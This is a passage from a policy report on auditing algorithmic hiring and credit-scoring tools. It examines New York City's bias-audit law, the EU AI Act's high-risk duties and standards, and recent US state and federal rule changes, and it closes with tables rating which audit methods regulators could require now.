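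The rules let several employers pool their applicant records for an audit, and an employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other employers' data. Averaging across employers can hide an unusually strict cut-off at one company. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all on tools from the vendor HireVue, appeared to share some of the same underlying results.

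Auditors may use test data when there are too few real records, and the city sets no standard for that data. About 16% of the reports used test data. One audit generated the applicants' scores at random, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate, so neither is useful evidence of how the tool treats real people.

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several it was unknown for a large majority of applicants. The city does not let auditors infer the missing traits, which avoids errors from guessing but leaves the data incomplete.

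Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the gaps could matter. If a tool selected s of the n known members of a group, and the group of another x applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate is between

s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x).

The lower limit applies if all x applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected every one. The upper limit applies if they all belong to the group and the tool selected every one. In another example from the city's rules, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, a ratio of 0.84, but the race or sex of another 250 people is unknown. If the white selection rate stays the same, the true ratio could be from 0.51 to 1.27.

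Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that these limits are extreme. Under these limits, 70% of the published ratios the researchers could check might be below 0.80. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28%. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, which the law does not require. If the tool selected 110 of the 250 unknown applicants in the city's example, the range would shrink to between 0.62 and 1.08.

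### Why published ratios still have value

Publication lets outsiders check the work of auditors and the department. Researchers found the random scores and the shared results only because employers had to post their audits. The Comptroller's review of the 32 companies also started from lists researchers had compiled from these public reports. Gerchick and colleagues have since released their dataset and code, so others can extend the analysis.

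The ratios can also help a regulator or a plaintiff decide where to look first. In the comparisons that Gerchick and colleagues examined, every ratio below 0.80 involved race, alone or combined with sex. A low ratio based on thousands of real applications to one employer would justify a closer look at that employer's hiring pipeline. Anyone relying on a high ratio would first need to check the cut-off, the source of the data and the number of applicants whose demographics are unknown.

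Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to change hiring by making employers measure their tools' results and reconsider whether they need the tools at all. There is some evidence that employers are reconsidering. One told the researchers that it uses such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that others have also avoided them. It isn't clear that avoiding the tools helps applicants, because human screeners may be more biased than the software, and employers do not have to publish ratios for human decisions.

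Nobody can yet tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, because too few employers publish audits and those who do often leave out the details needed to compare one year with the next. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register each audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, identify the version tested and keep old reports online. The agency would then publish all the audits in one place. These changes require no new statistical methods, and with them researchers could follow the same tool over several years without searching hundreds of websites.

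## Matching each component to what regulators can require

New York City's law requires an outside audit but sets very few requirements for what the audit must cover. The EU's AI Act is much broader, but most developers will check their own compliance, and the main duties for hiring and credit systems don't start until December 2027. In the United States, federal agencies withdrew rules in 2026 that a credit auditor could have relied on, and Colorado replaced its AI law with a less demanding one before the original took effect.

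### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that sorts CVs or scores loan applicants, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds and uses its own model is both provider and deployer.

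| Part of the Act | Main duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable risks and test against metrics and thresholds set beforehand | Which metrics and thresholds |
| Data (Article 10) | Use representative data; look for bias and correct it | Which groups to check; how large a gap matters |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level and state it in the instructions | What level is appropriate |
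| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Check compliance before release and after a substantial modification | Whether an outsider would agree |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | Collect and analyse performance data after release, following a plan | What should trigger an alarm |
| Explanation (Article 86) | Tell an affected person what part the system played and the main elements of the decision | Whether the person could change the result |

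Under Article 9, the provider itself chooses the measure and the threshold, as long as it does so before testing.

The provider usually judges the outcome too. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of hiring, credit, education and benefits systems do their own assessment through "internal control", without a notified body (an outside organisation that a government has designated to assess products). The procedure, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, does not require anyone outside the company to run the model. The provider verifies its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that its development process matches the documentation.

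National authorities can later demand documents and datasets, and source code in narrower circumstances. An amendment passed in 2026 lets bodies that enforce discrimination law obtain the documentation through those authorities. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to hiring and credit systems, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity to assess them.

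Some hiring tools will have a stronger supervisor, the Commission's AI Office. It supervises a résumé screener when the same company develops both the screener and the general-purpose AI model behind it. The office can order the company to provide access to the system and can appoint independent auditors. National authorities continue to supervise most systems that banks provide.

A substantial modification triggers a new conformity assessment, but if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider described in its original documentation do not count as substantial. A lender that retrains its model every month might therefore avoid reassessment by describing the retraining in advance, even though each new model could give different people recourse.

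The right to an explanation also does little to ensure recourse. The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out affected people's right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. A lender could accurately explain that it refused an applicant because of a short credit history, without checking whether any feasible change would have led to approval.

Separately, some deployers must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. The European Commission has published a draft questionnaire for this assessment (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The questionnaire would help an auditor in the same way as Canada's.

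### Sensitive data for bias tests

EU data protection law restricts the use of data on race, health, religion and other sensitive traits, which makes subgroup tests difficult. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened an exception that allows such data to be used to detect and correct bias. The exception now covers deployers as well as providers, and is no longer limited to high-risk AI systems. It applies only if the organisation cannot do this with other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records.

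Two of its conditions could obstruct an independent audit. First, no other party may receive or access the sensitive data. Read literally, this would stop a lender from giving an outside auditor a file of applicants' ethnicities. The auditor might instead send test code for the lender to run under observation, and receive only group totals. Second, the organisation must delete the data once it corrects the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A second auditor may then be unable to repeat the test. Guidance from the Commission on both points would make subgroup tests easier to plan.

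### Why the EU delayed the duties

The omnibus delayed most high-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including those for hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it delayed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It did not name the right to an explanation, which formally applied from August 2026. But that right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, so it probably has little effect before then.

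According to the regulation, the delay was mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were not ready on time. Enforcing the original date would have made compliance much more expensive, because companies would have had to guess what the law required and might have had to redo the work.

Critics object to the Act for different reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus allowed more time without fixing this. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, thinks that the Act gives the public too little. Most systems need no external audit before release, and providers can declare that a listed system is not high-risk. However, the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, as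 credit scoring does.

The delay also enlarges an exemption. A high-risk system that reaches the market before December 2027 stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale, so a vendor could keep selling an old hiring tool to new employers for years. The omnibus does not specify whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change. If retraining doesn't count, some of the oldest models could stay exempt the longest.

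### Progress on the technical standards

Providers can comply with the Act without following a European standard, but those that follow one cited in the EU's Official Journal are legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards in 2023. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

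One standard, EN 18286, is now available. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. It covers quality management systems, the procedures an organisation uses to develop and control its AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite and not specific to any sector. A lender could follow the standard fully and still have an impact ratio of 0.75, because good procedures do not guarantee a particular result.

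The standard that matters most for a bias audit is still a draft. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for prEN 18283, covers bias in data and bias that results from the design of an algorithm. Napolitano describes the draft's procedure:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting with the characteristics listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.
2. Choose a measure for each risk and justify the choice.
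3. Set the tolerances before testing.
4. Record all this in a "bias profile" within the technical documentation.

The draft also requires the provider to show that the system is acceptable, so scarce data count against the provider. This improves on rules that let an organisation benefit from testing too few people. Suppose a lender sets its tolerance at an impact ratio of 0.80 and approves 60% of group A and 54% of group B, a ratio of 0.90. If it tests 200 applicants per group, the 95% interval runs from 0.76 to 1.07, so the lender cannot show that the ratio is above 0.80. It would need about 860 applicants per group for an 80% chance of passing.

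But the lender could also choose a looser tolerance. With 4,000 applicants per group and an observed ratio of 0.75, the interval runs from 0.72 to 0.78, so the lender fails at a tolerance of 0.80 and passes at 0.70. The authorities will see the justification for that choice, but applicants will not because the bias profile is not public.

The draft requires tests of the data and the system's output, but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes. Napolitano's example of Facebook job ads shows why outcomes matter. In France, Facebook showed ads for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and ads for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. The campaign group Global Witness discovered this, and the French equality regulator later found it discriminatory. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the finding and said its algorithms aim to reach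 the people most interested.

The risk-management standard is at a similar stage. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a German public consultation on the draft, prEN 18228, that ended on 11 November 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that, to speed up the process, the standards bodies agreed in October 2025 to let drafts with a positive vote at the consultation stage skip the final formal vote. This may help them finish before December 2027, but it removes one opportunity to object. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) adds pressure for openness, which is especially important here because these standards will partly determine what counts as an acceptable disparity.

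### The United States

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required organisations to assess the impact of systems that make important decisions and to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations about its effect on innovation. In May 2026 he signed its replacement, SB 26-189, which drops the impact assessments. The replacement passed 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

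Colorado's new act takes effect for developers and deployers on 1 January 2027. It covers lending, jobs, housing, insurance, healthcare and public services, according to the General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Developers must document a system's intended uses, types of training data and known limitations, and tell deployers about material updates. People must receive notice that they are dealing with such a system. Anyone who gets an adverse decision is entitled to a plain-language description of the system's role within 30 days, and can ask for human review and for wrong data to be corrected.

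These rights can help an applicant whose income the lender recorded wrongly. They help less if the record is accurate and the model has learned to penalise something the applicant cannot change. They also work only if a person who has already lost out decides to act, and the low number of complaints in New York suggests that few people will. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must usually give the organisation 60 days to fix it before suing. This period makes early cooperation more attractive, but it also makes waiting to be caught less risky.

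Federal credit law changed more sharply. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and previously recognised disparate-impact claims, which challenge a neutral policy because of its unequal effects. A lender could defend such a policy by showing a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less unequal way. The bureau now says the Act does not authorise these claims. The Justice Department made a related argument about employment in June.

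The rule still bans intentional discrimination, including neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies as proxies to disadvantage a group. But a model can learn to use a proxy without anybody intending it. If a pipeline audit finds that a lender could halve its approval gap with an equally accurate model, federal credit law no longer gives the lender a clear reason to switch, though state law may, as may the Fair Housing Act for home loans. Lenders must still give refused applicants specific reasons, so an auditor can check whether those reasons match what drove the model's decision.

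Bank regulators also loosened their guidance. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on managing model risk. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new version covers testing, validation, monitoring and products from outside vendors. The guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI because these are changing quickly. The agencies say they want to tailor their approach to each bank's size and risks, citing industry feedback and their supervisory experience.

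That reasoning is sensible for a small bank with one simple model. But examiners will not criticise a bank for ignoring the guidance, so it gives an auditor little more than a shared vocabulary. The guidance also would not cover a language model that a bank added to read applicants' documents. The agencies plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

California has kept stricter rules, which two state agencies adopted in 2025. The Civil Rights Council's employment regulations, in effect since October 2025, require employers to keep records from automated systems for four years. They also make bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim or defence, including how recent and thorough it was and how the employer responded, but they do not require employers to test. An employer therefore has some reason to test well and fix what it finds, but may also fear creating evidence against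 itself.

California's privacy agency adopted a second set of rules for automated technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in important decisions. From January 2027, businesses must give notice before using such technology, explain its use on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. Many must also complete risk assessments. The agency narrowed its earlier drafts after businesses objected to the cost. The rules don't cover much of a lender's application data, because the state's privacy law exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law.

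### Who may audit, and what it costs

None of these laws sets up accreditation for credit or hiring auditors. The EU designates notified bodies for particular kinds of system, using a list of codes it added to the Act in 2026. The list covers regulated products and biometric systems but not credit scoring or recruitment, so a lender that wants an outside audit has to judge the auditor's competence itself. New York City does not approve auditors either.

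ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems. These certifiers assess an organisation's procedures, which they could do well without knowing how to test 50 subgroups or write an action set. The planted-fault trial suggested for comparing audit teams would be a more relevant exam for auditors, especially if it included one false lead and some data too thin to support a conclusion. A good auditor would find the real faults and acknowledge where the data were insufficient. Nobody has shown what the pass mark should be, so regulators would first need to give the exam to experienced auditors.

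Published costs are rough and mostly cover compliance as a whole. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical €170,000 high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes a much higher estimate to the Commission, €23,850 to €40,400 each for certain high-risk systems. That figure is second-hand and does not separate testing from paperwork. Amsterdam paid Deloitte €35,000, which falls within the higher range, but this covered a single review of one welfare model.

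Collecting evidence can cost as much as analysing it. In the earlier example of random approvals, about 60 borrowers defaulted. If each loan were €1,000 and the lender lost half of each defaulted loan, the defaults alone would cost it about €30,000. Querying a credit model a few thousand times costs almost nothing once the auditor has access. A regulator worried about burdens on small lenders should therefore consider the data each test needs before the computing time.

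### Five tests of readiness

Whether a regulator can sensibly require a component depends on an agreed definition of what to measure, a method that gives two auditors the same result, evidence from real use, obtainable data and access, and a pass mark the regulator can defend. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence for each method.

| Component | Agreed definition | Repeatable method | Field evidence | Data and access | Defensible pass mark |
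|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the model under audit | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes, if the law or contract grants it | Yes: decisions must match |
| Pipeline probing | Partly | For single tests, not for an overall diagnosis | Strong for a few cases | Hard: needs raw data, code and staff | No |
| Matched pairs | Yes | Yes | Strong | Yes | Yes, for direct use of a banned trait |
| Selection rates by group | Yes | Yes | Strong | Often missing group data | Disputed |
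| Subgroup tests | Partly: groups differ by audit | Yes, for flagging | Some | Often too few records | No |
| Tests for a changed population | Partly | Yes, under stated assumptions | Little | Partly: future data do not exist | No |
| Recourse verification | Yes, once the action set is fixed | Yes, for suitable models | Very little | Yes | Only for advice given to applicants |
| Monitoring | Yes | Yes | Some, mostly from hospitals | Outcomes arrive late or never | Yes, if the provider stated a limit before release |

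Matched pairs do better on the last test than selection rates do. Hardly anyone defends a model that refuses applicants because of their race, and the practice remains unlawful even under the new Regulation B. US law makes exceptions for other traits, such as allowing some credit scores to use age. A gap in selection rates is harder to judge because it may have a legitimate cause, and the disputed 0.80 threshold cannot show whether it does.

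Recourse verification software is available and gives repeatable results, but researchers have tested it mainly on stored datasets. Apparently nobody has followed refused applicants to see how many of those the software found to have recourse later obtained a loan. Pipeline probing, by contrast, has changed how people understand real systems, most clearly the health-risk algorithm, but much of this depended on researchers with unusual access asking the right question.

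A binding performance limit needs all five. A duty to do something, such as keep a log or run a pilot, needs no numerical pass mark, because the regulator can check whether the organisation did it. A disclosure requirement also needs no pass mark and can rest on less field evidence, but it still needs a clear definition and a repeatable method so that readers can compare the results. Components with weaker support than this need trials first.

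| Component | Can be required now | Can be required as disclosure only | Needs trials first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and independence | A sealed copy of the system; measures set before testing; a rerun of logged decisions | The auditor's access, payment and any redactions | Oblivious audits; checks using private knowledge; proofs that hide the model |
| Pipeline probing | Records of who chose the target and which alternatives they considered; counts of people removed in cleaning | Every stage tested, the results, and the gaps of rejected models | A verdict on the overall cause; standard tests of how staff respond to wrong outputs |
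| Querying the model | Matched pairs with a stopping rule fixed in advance | Selection rates and impact ratios with intervals; the share of discordant pairs; how many people's groups are unknown | Active selection of queries; a pass based on an adaptive search |
| Subgroup tests | Tests of a list of groups agreed in advance, with a correction for multiple tests | Flagged and unresolved groups, with the smallest gap the audit could detect | Certificates that a model is adequate for a subgroup; bias bounties before release |
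| Changed populations | A silent run, then a limited pilot with a stopping rule | Worst-case figures and their assumptions; results on contributed test sets | A pass mark for worst-case performance |
| Recourse | Proof that any change the lender recommends is possible and would reverse the decision | Shares of "yes", "no" and "cannot tell", with the action set | Limits on fixed predictions; advice that aims to improve real qualifications |
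| Monitoring | Logs of changes and decisions; a test of the stated error limit; new tests after specified changes | Alarms, responses and error rates by group, including rates that remain unknown | Alarms that use no outcomes as grounds for action; random approval of refused applicants |

The recourse entry in the first column is modest, but it would stop a harm that researchers have already measured. A lender can avoid recommending impossible routes to approval by checking each recommendation against the current model before sending the letter, without having to offer every applicant a route.

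The main risk of putting so much in the second column is that each organisation decides for itself whether it has to disclose anything, as happened in New York. A disclosure rule would therefore need the wider scope and public register that researchers have proposed for New York. In the EU, a natural first step would be to publish a short version of the bias profile. It could give the measure, the tolerance, the reason for each and the result, without revealing the model or anybody's data. Authorities and the public could then see whether one lender had set its tolerance at 0.70 while its competitors used 0.85.

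The table describes what the methods can support, but a regulator still needs the legal power to use them. From December 2027, EU authorities could use the Act's duties on risk management, data and monitoring to ask for much of the first column, but they have no equally clear basis for recourse checks. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, with a template that providers need not use. The guidance could recommend that providers state error limits in advance and log every change, but providers would keep some freedom over what triggers an alarm.

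In the United States, Colorado's attorney general must write rules on what people are told after an adverse decision. Those rules could require that any advice be possible to follow, but it is uncertain whether the act allows them to go further. Bank examiners can ask about monitoring but cannot treat a departure from the April guidance as a failing. A state could do more under its own lending law.

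The trials in the third column could run in regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which companies can develop and test AI systems before release. Each EU member state must have at least one by 2 August 2027. The first trials could be the planted-fault comparison of audit teams and the test that gives loan officers deliberately wrong recommendations, neither of which would affect a real applicant. But the sandboxes may open only four months before the high-risk duties begin, so authorities that want results before the duties begin would need to plan the trials in the first half of 2027.
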